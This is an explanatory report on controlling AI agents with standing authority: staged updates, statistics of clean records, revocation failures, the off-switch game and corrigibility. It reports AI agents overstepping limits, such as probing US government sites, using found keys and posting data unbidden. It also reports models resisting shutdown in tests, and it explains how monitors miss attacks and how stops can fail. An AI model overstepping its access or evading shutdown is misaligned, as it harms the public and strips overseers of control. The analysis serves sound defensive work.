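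CrowdStrike defends frequent updates by saying they let products adapt quickly to new threats. A customer who waits a week for a new pattern may be exposed that week to an attack the pattern would have stopped.

The 30-minute stages described above would delay a good update by about 87 minutes for the average machine. Suppose one update in 10,000 is as faulty as the July one, and a new attack infects 100 machines an hour until the update protects them. Staging prevents about 849 crashes per update on average and allows about 144 extra infections. Staging is worthwhile unless an infection does more than about six times as much harm as a crash, which ransomware on an important server easily could.

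But the stages could last five minutes instead of 30. The delay would then allow only about 24 extra infections, and the break-even ratio would rise to about 35. Stages this short would catch a crash like July's if the release stopped automatically, but they would miss a fault that develops over hours, such as a slow memory leak.

The defense is also weak for this update, which was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. Delaying it by a day would have reduced customers' protection very little. CrowdStrike could reasonably use short stages for a pattern that blocks an attack already under way and much longer ones for a pattern that only collects data. Customers who set their own delays on content updates should make the same distinction, because delaying every update would also delay the urgent patterns.

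### What applies to AI agents

An ordinary programming error in CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor caused the outage, not an AI agent. The sensor was working as a fixed automatic system. Falcon also includes AI models, but CrowdStrike says Rapid Response Content is separate from them. The case is therefore no evidence about whether agents make good decisions.

It is good evidence about how one supplier's mistake can reach many customers. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same defensive agent, and each limits it to 20 disconnections a night. If the supplier sends out a faulty instruction, the agents could disconnect 10,000 laptops in one night without any hospital's limit being exceeded. A fault that crashed the agent's host computers wouldn't count towards the limits at all. Neighbouring hospitals might also fail together, so they couldn't take each other's patients. (An intruder who captured the supplier's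 update channel could cause the same harm deliberately.)

The distinction between code and data is even less useful for an agent. A supplier can change an agent's behaviour by editing its written instructions, its list of tools or the notes it keeps in memory, without changing the model. Hospitals should roll out those edits in stages, as carefully as they would a new model. They should also check whether the agent's good record includes cases like the new one, since the four patterns that worked before the outage had not tested field 21.

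Staged release will probably catch fewer faults in agents than in updates like the July file. That file would have crashed almost any computer in the first ring, and the computer's owner would have noticed. A faulty agent may work normally until it meets a particular kind of intrusion, and its mistakes can look like legitimate responses. A hospital that tries a new version on ten laptops for half an hour, with no intrusion, learns almost nothing about how it will behave in an attack. The supplier would have to run realistic test intrusions on the first ring, and somebody would have to check whether each response was right.

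In 2026 CrowdStrike introduced a service that combines analysts with AI agents and is meant to stop AI-accelerated breaches "at machine speed". Its customers should find out whether their control over content updates also covers changes to the agents.

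## How automatic responses become less safe over time

Sensible limits on standing authority can stop protecting an organization after a few years, even though nobody decided to weaken them. Good results encourage managers to widen the permission, and staff work around safeguards that slow them down. Opponents learn what triggers a response, intruders take over channels that the system trusts, and operators get out of practice.

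### What a clean record can show

Army Cyber Command plans to loosen the limits on its defensive agents step by step as they perform well. That is much safer than granting full authority at once, but a run without failures is weaker evidence than it seems.

The limit given earlier, a failure rate of up to about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials, comes from a short calculation. If an agent fails with probability *ε* on each action, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean actions in a row is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. The limit is the failure rate that makes this chance 5 percent:

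(1 − *ε*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *ε* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean actions, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 30 failures a day for an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day. The exact formula is better for small records. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on controls for AI agents, calculates that the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9 percent after ten clean approvals.

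These figures are upper limits. The expected failure rate is lower. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next action fails after *n* clean actions is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.1 percent after 1,000. At 10,000 actions a day, that still means about ten failures a day.

The same paper points out that a record built under human review measures how often an agent fails with review, but the owner needs to know how often it would fail without it. If reviewers stop 80 percent of an agent's mistakes and the log counts only the rest, the agent's actual mistake rate is five times the recorded rate. People still check the work of Army Cyber Command's agents, so the agents' good record so far also reflects their supervisors' checks.

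An agent can also pass if it is given enough attempts. If its owner requires 1,000 clean actions in a row and restarts the count after each failure, an agent with a constant failure rate of 0.3 percent will pass after about 6,400 actions on average. The owner should judge the agent on all its actions since it last changed, rather than on its best run.

The formula's most important assumption is that future cases resemble past ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 clean actions were responses to real intruders, the failure rate against intruders could still be about 14 percent. An intruder can also choose the situation the agent faces. If a situation that misleads the agent comes up by chance once in 1,000 cases, an intruder who discovers it can produce it every time.

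### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

Bruce Blair (2015) claimed that until 1977, US Minuteman missile crews already had the code to the lock that was supposed to restrain them, and that the code was eight zeros. Blair later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, but he knew the system firsthand. According to the National Park Service, he served in the Air Force in the early 1970s as a launch officer for ten Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for 40 more. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports his explanation that the Air Force worried more about obstacles to a timely launch than about an unauthorized one.

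After the House Armed Services Committee asked about the claim, the Air Force denied it, telling Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

Blair answered by citing the Air Force's own 1973 technical manual, in which the code switches were set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". That phrase might refer only to the switches' position between launches, but Blair added that the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. He also said that he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the zeros stayed in place during the firing sequence.

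A declassified Air Force history that Blair quotes supports the more important part of his claim. It records that in 1977 the missile command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". The crews had therefore held the code, so any other eight digits would have protected the missiles from a disloyal crew no better than eight zeros.

The change followed from a plan to save money. The command wanted to employ fewer crews, who would work longer hours, and to make those hours bearable it planned to let one officer nap on duty. This weakened the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons, so the command installed a lock that needed a code from outside. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along and the Air Force had ignored it. If so, the two-person rule had failed long before the command installed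 the lock to compensate.

People who care about getting the work done will prop open a locked door, because the delay is certain and the danger is unlikely. Norman (2004) calls this the dedicated worker problem in *With safety and security, more can be less*. Users of coding agents who turn off permission checks are much like these workers. A hospital that wants its staff to keep using a safeguard should therefore measure how much of their time it takes, and treat a long delay as a safety fault.

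### Provoking the response

In June 1982, Israel sent drones towards Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley to imitate attacking aircraft. The Syrian crews turned on their radars and fired, which revealed their positions and used up missiles. Israeli forces then destroyed most of the 19 batteries within hours. People operated the batteries, but they responded predictably to a signal that Israel could fake.

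An automatic defense becomes weaker with use because an opponent can learn something about what triggers it from each visible response. An opponent can also feed false data to the system that decides how to respond, causing it to ignore an attack or act against a healthy machine.

The Army's plan to lure attackers away from its most valuable systems relies on the same weakness. If deception works against an attacker's agent, the Army should expect it to work sometimes against its own agents. The best protection is to ensure that attackers gain little by provoking an agent. An intruder who can trick the hospital's agent into disconnecting one laptop for an hour does little damage, but one who can trick it into shutting down the pharmacy can do serious damage.

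### Updates that carried an attack

In June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to distribute NotPetya, malware that left victims' data unrecoverable. It spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers.

In 2020, intruders hid code in updates for Orion, a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the updates. The intruders went further into far fewer networks, including those of nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government blamed Russian intelligence for the operation.

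The Orion updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. A signature shows that an update came from the supplier, but not that the supplier knew what was in it. Customers had good reason to install updates promptly, and after years of harmless updates they had little reason to inspect new ones closely.

Staged release, which CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 outage, would have helped less against attacks delivered through a supplier's updates. The hidden Orion code waited up to two weeks before contacting its controllers, so half-hour stages would have revealed nothing. NotPetya did its damage quickly, so stages might have exposed it, but attackers who control a supplier's update system can skip them, so a delay protects against these attackers only if the customer enforces it.

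Intruders can change more in an AI agent, since its instructions and tools may arrive through the same channel as its software. The hospital should therefore protect the list of machines its agent may act on with a key that the supplier doesn't hold. A corrupted update could then cause the agent to make bad decisions, but couldn't give it authority over the servers.

### Operators who no longer intervene

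On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recovered. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the copilots hadn't trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Patriot crews had also lost practice as their weapon became more automatic.

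Suppose the hospital's analysts isolate 50 machines a year by hand, and then an agent takes over all but one. The analysts now practise once a year, and the case the agent leaves to them is probably the hardest. The hospital could have them work one shift a month without the agent's help, but responses would be slower during that shift.

Skilled operators also need the habit of speaking up. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, notes that a sonar operator and a technician hadn't questioned their captain, though their jobs required them to. According to the article, the crew's culture went from highly reliable to unreliable within hours. The crew deferred to a person, but people may defer in a similar way to an agent that has been right for a year.

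### Whether more safeguards help

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding another check, the obvious remedy, can backfire. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, his 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, gives three reasons, which Norman summarizes. One event can defeat several safeguards at once. People check less carefully when they know others are checking too. And an organization that feels safer takes more risks.

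The space shuttle Challenger illustrates two of these. Each rubber seal in its booster rockets had a backup, but in 1986 the failure of a primary seal also caused its backup to fail. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) add in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the backup had helped convince managers that a launch in cold weather was safe.

All three could affect an AI agent. Suppose the hospital adds a second AI model to check the agent's decisions. If both models read the same falsified log, both may be wrong. The analyst knows that two models have reviewed the evidence and reads it less carefully, and the director allows the agent to act on servers because it now has a checker.

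How much this matters depends on how quickly people become less careful. Sagan assumed that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) compared this with a milder assumption, that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The table applies both assumptions to reviewers who would each catch 75 percent of wrong actions if they worked alone, and whose mistakes are assumed to be independent.

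| Reviewers | Caught if each loses 15 points | Caught if each keeps 85 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn considers the milder assumption more plausible but stresses that nobody has published data on the real decline. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three reasons, but it isn't field evidence either. Under both assumptions, adding a second reviewer helps, but adding a sixth is wasteful or harmful.

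Researchers who study high-reliability organizations are more optimistic. They began by studying groups that had few accidents despite dangerous work, such as the aircraft carrier crews in Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. *High reliability organizations* (2019) repeats Sagan's list of traits these researchers think such groups share. The list includes leaders who put safety first, constant training, authority for the people closest to a problem, and redundancy, which Sagan regards as a source of failures.

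The evidence hasn't settled the dispute. Leveson and colleagues observe that the nuclear near misses Sagan collected could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defenses worked. They also note that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, which is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic views.

They argue that air traffic control, one of the reliable organizations, is safe because its designers kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Researchers studied the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when aircraft could usually wait or divert. A system that responds at machine speed leaves no such time for correction. The optimists' findings therefore apply to an AI agent only if its owner restores that time, for instance by limiting how many machines the agent can disconnect before a person can review its actions.

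### Renewing authority by a fresh decision

*Organizing for Reliability* retells a story, possibly a legend, about an officer who asked why a gun drill included a certain step. Nobody knew until a veteran of the First World War explained that it was left over from when a soldier had to hold the horses. Permissions can also remain in force after the reasons for them are gone, as Eisenhower's advance nuclear orders did. The remedy is to let each permission lapse unless a named person reviews what has changed and grants it again.

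Short terms also fit the statistics. On the same assumption that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that an agent with *n* clean actions will complete *m* more without failure is:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 clean actions, the chance that the next 100 will all be clean is 91 percent, but the chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean is only 9 percent. The record supports a short extension of authority, and later extensions can be longer as the record grows.

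Aviation offers a model for granting authority in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that about 1,000 test flights can't justify confidence in the hundreds of millions of flights an aircraft type may eventually make, but they may justify the first six months with a small fleet. Those flights then help to justify the next six months. The argument also relies on prior evidence that the software has no relevant faults. Nobody can offer such evidence for an agent built on a language model, so its authority should be granted for shorter periods.

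When the hospital renews the agent's authority, someone other than the team that benefits from it should review whether the agent still needs each permission. Changing a password doesn't count as renewal. Air Force teams change the Minuteman launch codes every year, in site visits that can take 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This makes old codes useless to a thief, but nobody has to reconsider who should hold authority.

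### Testing after changes and under attack

When an agent or its surroundings change, its past record becomes weaker evidence that it is safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for reusing evidence about self-driving cars after a software change, including one that assumes the change was an improvement. Retraining an agent to fix one mistake may cause another, so its owner can't make that assumption. If a supplier updates the hospital's agent every two weeks and it makes 200 decisions a day, it makes only 2,800 between updates. Even a perfect record over that period can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.1 percent. The rest of the evidence has to come from direct tests of the new version, which the hospital should repeat when it installs a new records system, even if the agent hasn't changed.

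Some tests should be mock attacks. US nuclear sites stage them with equipment resembling laser tag, and Bunn reports that they have exposed weaknesses even though the guards know when a test is under way. He recommends that independent teams design tests of guards' performance, because a guard force is unlikely to consider seriously that its own members may be shirking. He also warns that a force that can defeat three attackers may fail against ten, so passing a test shows only that the force can stop the attack that the testers tried. The Army plans automated mock attacks on its cyber defenses, according to The Vanguard USA. Testers of an agent with standing authority should try to provoke a harmful response as well as to break in.

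### Recording near misses

Serious failures are rare, so an owner learns more from near misses. For the hospital's agent, these would include disconnections that staff reversed within minutes, requests that a reviewer refused, and attempts to use a credential outside its permission.

Organizations often misread such events or keep them quiet. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA managers dismissed a foam strike by grouping it with earlier strikes that had done no serious harm. Sagan argues in *Limits of safety* (1995) that members' narrow interests limit what an organization learns from accidents and near-accidents. A team that wants more authority for its agent has a similar reason to record a refused request as a success for the safeguards.

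The number of reports is also an ambiguous measure of safety. Blair cites nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, from mechanical failures to deliberate rule violations, which could reflect poor safety, honest reporting or both. Recording how many safeguards had failed before something stopped the event is more informative. Suppose an agent tries 20 times a month to reach a server outside its permission, and the lock stops 99 percent of attempts. The agent will get through about once every five months. Its record will show no violations until then, so the hospital should cut its authority because of the attempts rather than wait for one to succeed.

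## Taking authority back from fixed systems and from AI agents

If the hospital cuts its agent's authority after those attempts on the server, the agent won't stop the moment the director decides. Revocation means withdrawing authority already granted and making the withdrawal take effect. It has four steps:

- Deciding means noticing a reason to withdraw the authority and choosing to do so.
- Reaching the system means getting that decision to every place where the authority still works.
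- Stopping new actions means that those places refuse any further request.
- Dealing with actions under way means finishing, cancelling or reversing whatever has already begun.

### What a slow stop costs

Suppose a group of agents takes 20 actions a second and needs 90 seconds to stop: 60 for a person to decide, 20 for the order to reach every agent and 10 for the tools to start refusing requests. The group would take 20 × 90 = 1,800 more actions after the first sign of trouble. Delivering the order instantly would prevent 400 of them, while having software decide instantly would prevent 1,200.

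Limits set in advance also help. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes time limits as a poor fit for fast agents and suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. A credential that lasts a minute would let this group take 1,200 actions, but one that allows 100 actions would run out in five seconds.

Deciding can take much longer than 60 seconds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI adopted in August for training and testing its strongest models. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring raises a concern. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that hour, the group in the example would take 72,000 actions, but the rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

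OpenAI wants to go further, with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These procedures would give the monitoring software its own standing authority to stop agents, and the software could stop the wrong ones.

The software also has to detect the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight every time. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI rebuilt that system after the breach, so it should be able to detect that one.

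### Changing a mode and stopping an agent

| Step | Patriot in automatic mode | The hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | The crew sees that automatic fire has become unsafe | Somebody spots a bad action among many ordinary ones |
| Reaching the system | The operator is sitting at the console | The order has to reach every copy, subtask and tool |
| Stopping new actions | The operator changes the mode | Each tool has to refuse the agent's credentials |
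| Actions under way | The crew can order a missile to destroy itself | Staff reconnect machines and cancel queued jobs, if they can find them |

When a Patriot operator leaves automatic mode, the system's permission to fire on its own ends, and only missiles already in the air are unaffected. The order to stop may still come too late, as the Gettysburg's cease-fire order did.

An agent's authority can outlast the agent, which may have started subtasks, saved instructions for a later session or passed its access to other programs. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful stop don't rule this out. Suppose the hospital's agent has queued an order that will isolate the records server at 03:05. At 03:00 the administrator cancels the agent's task, revokes its credential and sees its process end. Another program still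 isolates the server at 03:05, because the queue accepted the order before the credential was revoked.

| Sign of a stop | What it proves | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges the cancellation | The service received the request and may have tried to comply | Subtasks and queued jobs finish |
| The agent's process ends | One program has stopped | Jobs on other machines continue |
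| The issuer revokes a credential | That credential no longer works with the issuer | Credentials derived from it still work |
| One provider reports no open work | Nothing remains at that provider | A message from another provider arrives later |

Zhu and Wang propose recording a cut-off, after which nobody can issue new authority under the old grant, and putting a "fence" at every tool that can change something. The fence rejects any request that depends on the old grant. In their tests, cancelling the task alone let an already scheduled action through, while a cut-off with a fence blocked it. They count a stop as proven only when every service involved has accounted for its outstanding work. If one can't, the result is "indeterminate", however long the owner waits. Even a proven stop doesn't undo finished actions.

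Agent software often lacks such fences. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) examined six widely used agent frameworks and found that none reliably blocked every action after a pause, cancellation or timeout. An action could still take effect after the framework reported that it had stopped. The paper is a preprint by one researcher who proposes his own remedy, but that remedy, a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through, is similar to Zhu and Wang's.

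A revocation can also fail after the receiver has acknowledged it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways, which are programs that check an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool. Two receivers each forwarded revocations to four gateways. The researchers then blocked one receiver's link to its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the sender had no sign of a problem, but 112 of the next 225 requests still took effect.

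The share is close to half because the researchers had assigned about half the requests to the uninformed gateways, so it isn't an estimate of how often such faults occur. They also ran the test with an agent that chose its own next steps. The gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later requests when the revocation reached every gateway. When it didn't reach them all, 344 requests got through and caused 145 changes. Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every known gateway confirms that it is refusing requests and a separate check of the tools finds no new effects for a set time. Even then, a gateway that nobody has listed could still let requests through.

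The opposite mistake is to stop too much. *VERA* (2026) requires that an agent stay active if it has authority from another valid source. For example, the hospital's security agent and its maintenance staff might both use the same scanning program. Revoking the security agent's authority should end the scans it ordered and leave the maintenance scans running. Zhu and Wang add that any continuing work needs fresh approval under the other grant, because otherwise the revoked authority would continue under a new name.

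Sorting this out takes time, so in an emergency the hospital may prefer to stop everything and restore the maintenance scans later. Axios describes a commercial product, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, that lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

Contracts can help settle what revocation covers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes agreements under which withdrawing an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its subagents. This could clarify who is liable for what a subagent does after the withdrawal, but the tools still have to reject the credentials. The paper also relays NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. That would nearly eliminate the delay in stopping actions the hardware can recognize as out of bounds,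 but it would not help with harmful actions within bounds.

### The off-switch game

Losing its authority can also prevent an agent from reaching its goal, which may give it a reason to resist. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple model to ask when an agent would let a person switch it off. A robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure how much the human would value a certain action. It has three choices:

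- act immediately, bypassing the human
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth zero

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |
| Wait for a perfectly informed person | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
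| Wait for that person when the delay halves the gain | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 | 4.5 |
| Wait for a person who is wrong one time in five | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 | 6.8 |

If the person responds without delay, deferring to them is worth 2 more than acting immediately, which is exactly the average loss they prevent. Once the delay reduces the gain by more than about 22 percent, acting immediately is better. So time pressure, the usual reason for granting standing authority, also removes the robot's reason to defer.

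That reason is also weaker when the person makes mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for a person's judgment, even if the person is always right, and it does worse by waiting if the person can be wrong. Their paper therefore recommends building agents that are uncertain about what people want. But an agent that is too uncertain is of little use, and extra uncertainty does more harm when the agent has more actions to choose from.

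*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit the model's assumption that the human knows what the action is worth, but a night analyst often doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn might disable its off switch, gather information and then decide for itself. The hospital's agent, built on a language model, may not weigh expected values. The game is more useful for identifying incentives a designer should avoid than for predicting what a particular agent will do.

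### Corrigibility and its critics

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to switch it off. The corrigibility problem is to design an agent that accepts being switched off but otherwise pursues its goal normally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace concern about this problem to Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that even an agent that doesn't value its own survival would avoid being switched off if being off would stop it from reaching its goal. Soares and colleagues tried to solve the problem in 2015 by adjusting the agent's goal. At best, they could make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, which is weak protection because an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working.

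Critics reply that an AI system has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. This is true of a Phalanx, which has no plans that a shutdown could interrupt. The argument is less convincing for agents that plan, and AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in some tests.

The dispute matters less when the agent has no access to the control that revokes its authority. The hospital's servers can stop accepting the agent's credentials whether or not the agent agrees. But an agent that exceeded its scope before the revocation, as several did in tests in 2026, might have obtained another credential that the hospital doesn't know about.

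### When authority should end

The hospital should decide in advance what ends its agent's authority, since during an attack nobody will have time to discuss it.

| Condition | The hospital's rule | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Permission ends at 6 a.m. | A clock at each tool |
| End of the emergency | Server credentials lapse when the incident closes | A named person closes it, with a time limit in case nobody does |
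| Restored contact | The agent reports what it did and goes back to asking | A signed message from the administrator's system |
| Conditions outside those tested | After a change of records system, the agent may only raise alerts | A comparison of the network with the test conditions |
| Changed model | A new version starts without authority over servers | A version check at each tool |
| Any action out of scope | The agent may only raise alerts until a person has reviewed it | A refused request at a tool |

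Expiry is the most reliable of these because it works even if nobody decides anything and no message gets through. Taking authority back once contact is restored is harder, and Feaver and Geers doubted that this part of nuclear pre-delegation would go smoothly. The hospital can avoid some confusion by naming one administrator whose first message ends the agent's emergency powers.

Some of these conditions can arise in the middle of a task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that an agent's authority should depend at all times on whether the evidence for trusting it still applies. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, the test results are still accurate but no longer describe the agent's situation. The system could then lower the agent's trading limits, require approval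 for each order or restrict it to giving advice. If the market calms down, the agent can regain authority, but never more than its owner originally allowed.

Each time the agent's authority changes, the system increases a counter called the epoch. Suppose the system approves an order in epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. If the agent's limit shrinks before the order goes out, the epoch becomes 42, and the program that submits orders rejects the old approval. The hospital could run the same check before a queued command isolates a server.

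Shajari tested the idea only in one trading prototype with a simulated broker, and the method works only if a person or a system detects the change in conditions. In network defense, an attack may itself create conditions that the agent's tests didn't cover, so a strict rule would withdraw the agent's authority just when the hospital needed it. To avoid that, the hospital has to include realistic attacks in its tests and decide which smaller set of actions the agent may still take in unfamiliar conditions.

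### When contact is lost

An agent that loses contact with its owner can't receive a revocation, so the owner must decide beforehand what the agent will do in that case. The strictest option is for it to stop. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a control system that bars an agent from acting if it can't reach the authority vouching for it and its last check is too old.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a less strict design for supercomputers. It always allows reversible actions, but allows irreversible ones only under an unexpired lease, a short permission that the agent's machine must keep renewing. The machine counts the lease from the time it asked for renewal and subtracts a safety margin. With a 60-second lease and a five-second margin, a machine that asks at 02:00:00 must stop irreversible actions by 02:00:55.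 If the controller grants the lease at 02:00:03 and counts from then, it treats the lease as active until 02:01:03. The machine therefore always gives up its authority before the controller can give it to another agent.

A shorter lease allows fewer late actions but makes brief network faults more disruptive. With a ten-second lease, a router that takes 30 seconds to restart would disarm every agent behind it.

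The best default depends on what silence probably means and which mistake is worse, as it does when a hold expires unanswered. For the hospital, allowing all reversible actions would be too permissive, since disconnecting 400 laptops is reversible but would still disrupt its work. The agent could keep its authority over laptops, within the usual limit of 20 a night, and lose any authority over servers.

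### Revocation as a way to disarm the defender

An intruder can try to trigger any rule that ends an agent's authority. *EHV* acknowledges that an attacker who can cut the link to the vouching authority can force every agent in the area to halt, and it recommends backup links and sites. These help only if the attacker can't disable them too.

An intruder might also use false evidence to trigger a revocation. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested a bait credential that automatically revoked any agent that used it. In one run, this caught three attacking agents within a minute of their receiving the bait and blocked their next 58 requests. In another, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key instead used the bait, which looked like a leaked key, and lost its access. An intruder who recognized such bait at the hospital could leave it where the defensive agent would find it.

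Revocation is negative control, and making it easier to trigger weakens the "always" side. The experiment gave each agent its own signed identity, so revoking one didn't stop the others. The hospital should give each copy of its agent a separate signed identity too. An automatic trigger could limit an agent to reversible actions and alert a person, who would decide whether to revoke its remaining authority.

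Other defenses should keep working without the agent. If an intruder disarmed it for ten minutes, the server's transfer limit described earlier would keep the theft to 6 gigabytes of patient records instead of 60.

### OpenAI's September 2026 pause

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September 2026, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). In one, its agents found developer keys at the Department of Education that gave access to government data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which nobody had told them to do. The incidents don't appear to have exposed any non-public information.

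The pause shows that a company can stop work on a very large scale when it controls the computers. It is weak evidence of how quickly a company can do this, because the report doesn't give the time from the order to the last action. Deciding seems to have been the slow step, since the incidents dated from the summer, though it isn't clear when OpenAI learned of each one. Pausing training also couldn't retract what the agents had already posted, so OpenAI had to warn the agencies involved.

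Restarting may be harder than stopping. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. In an earlier pause, after the attack on Hugging Face in July, the company halted research workloads in which its strongest models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It assessed each one before letting it resume, and in mid-August many involving its upcoming Astra model were still waiting. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

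OpenAI could accept those delays because nobody was relying on the training runs to keep an attacker out. A hospital that paused its defensive agent during an intrusion would need something else to take over immediately, such as a playbook or an analyst. It could face the same problem if the developer of the agent's underlying model switched the model off. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, would require AI companies to keep a way to turn off, slow or pause their own models. The bill strengthens "never". The White House's June memorandum strengthens "always" by protecting US forces from a supplier's shutdown, but a hospital has no such protection, so its playbook should be able to run without the model.
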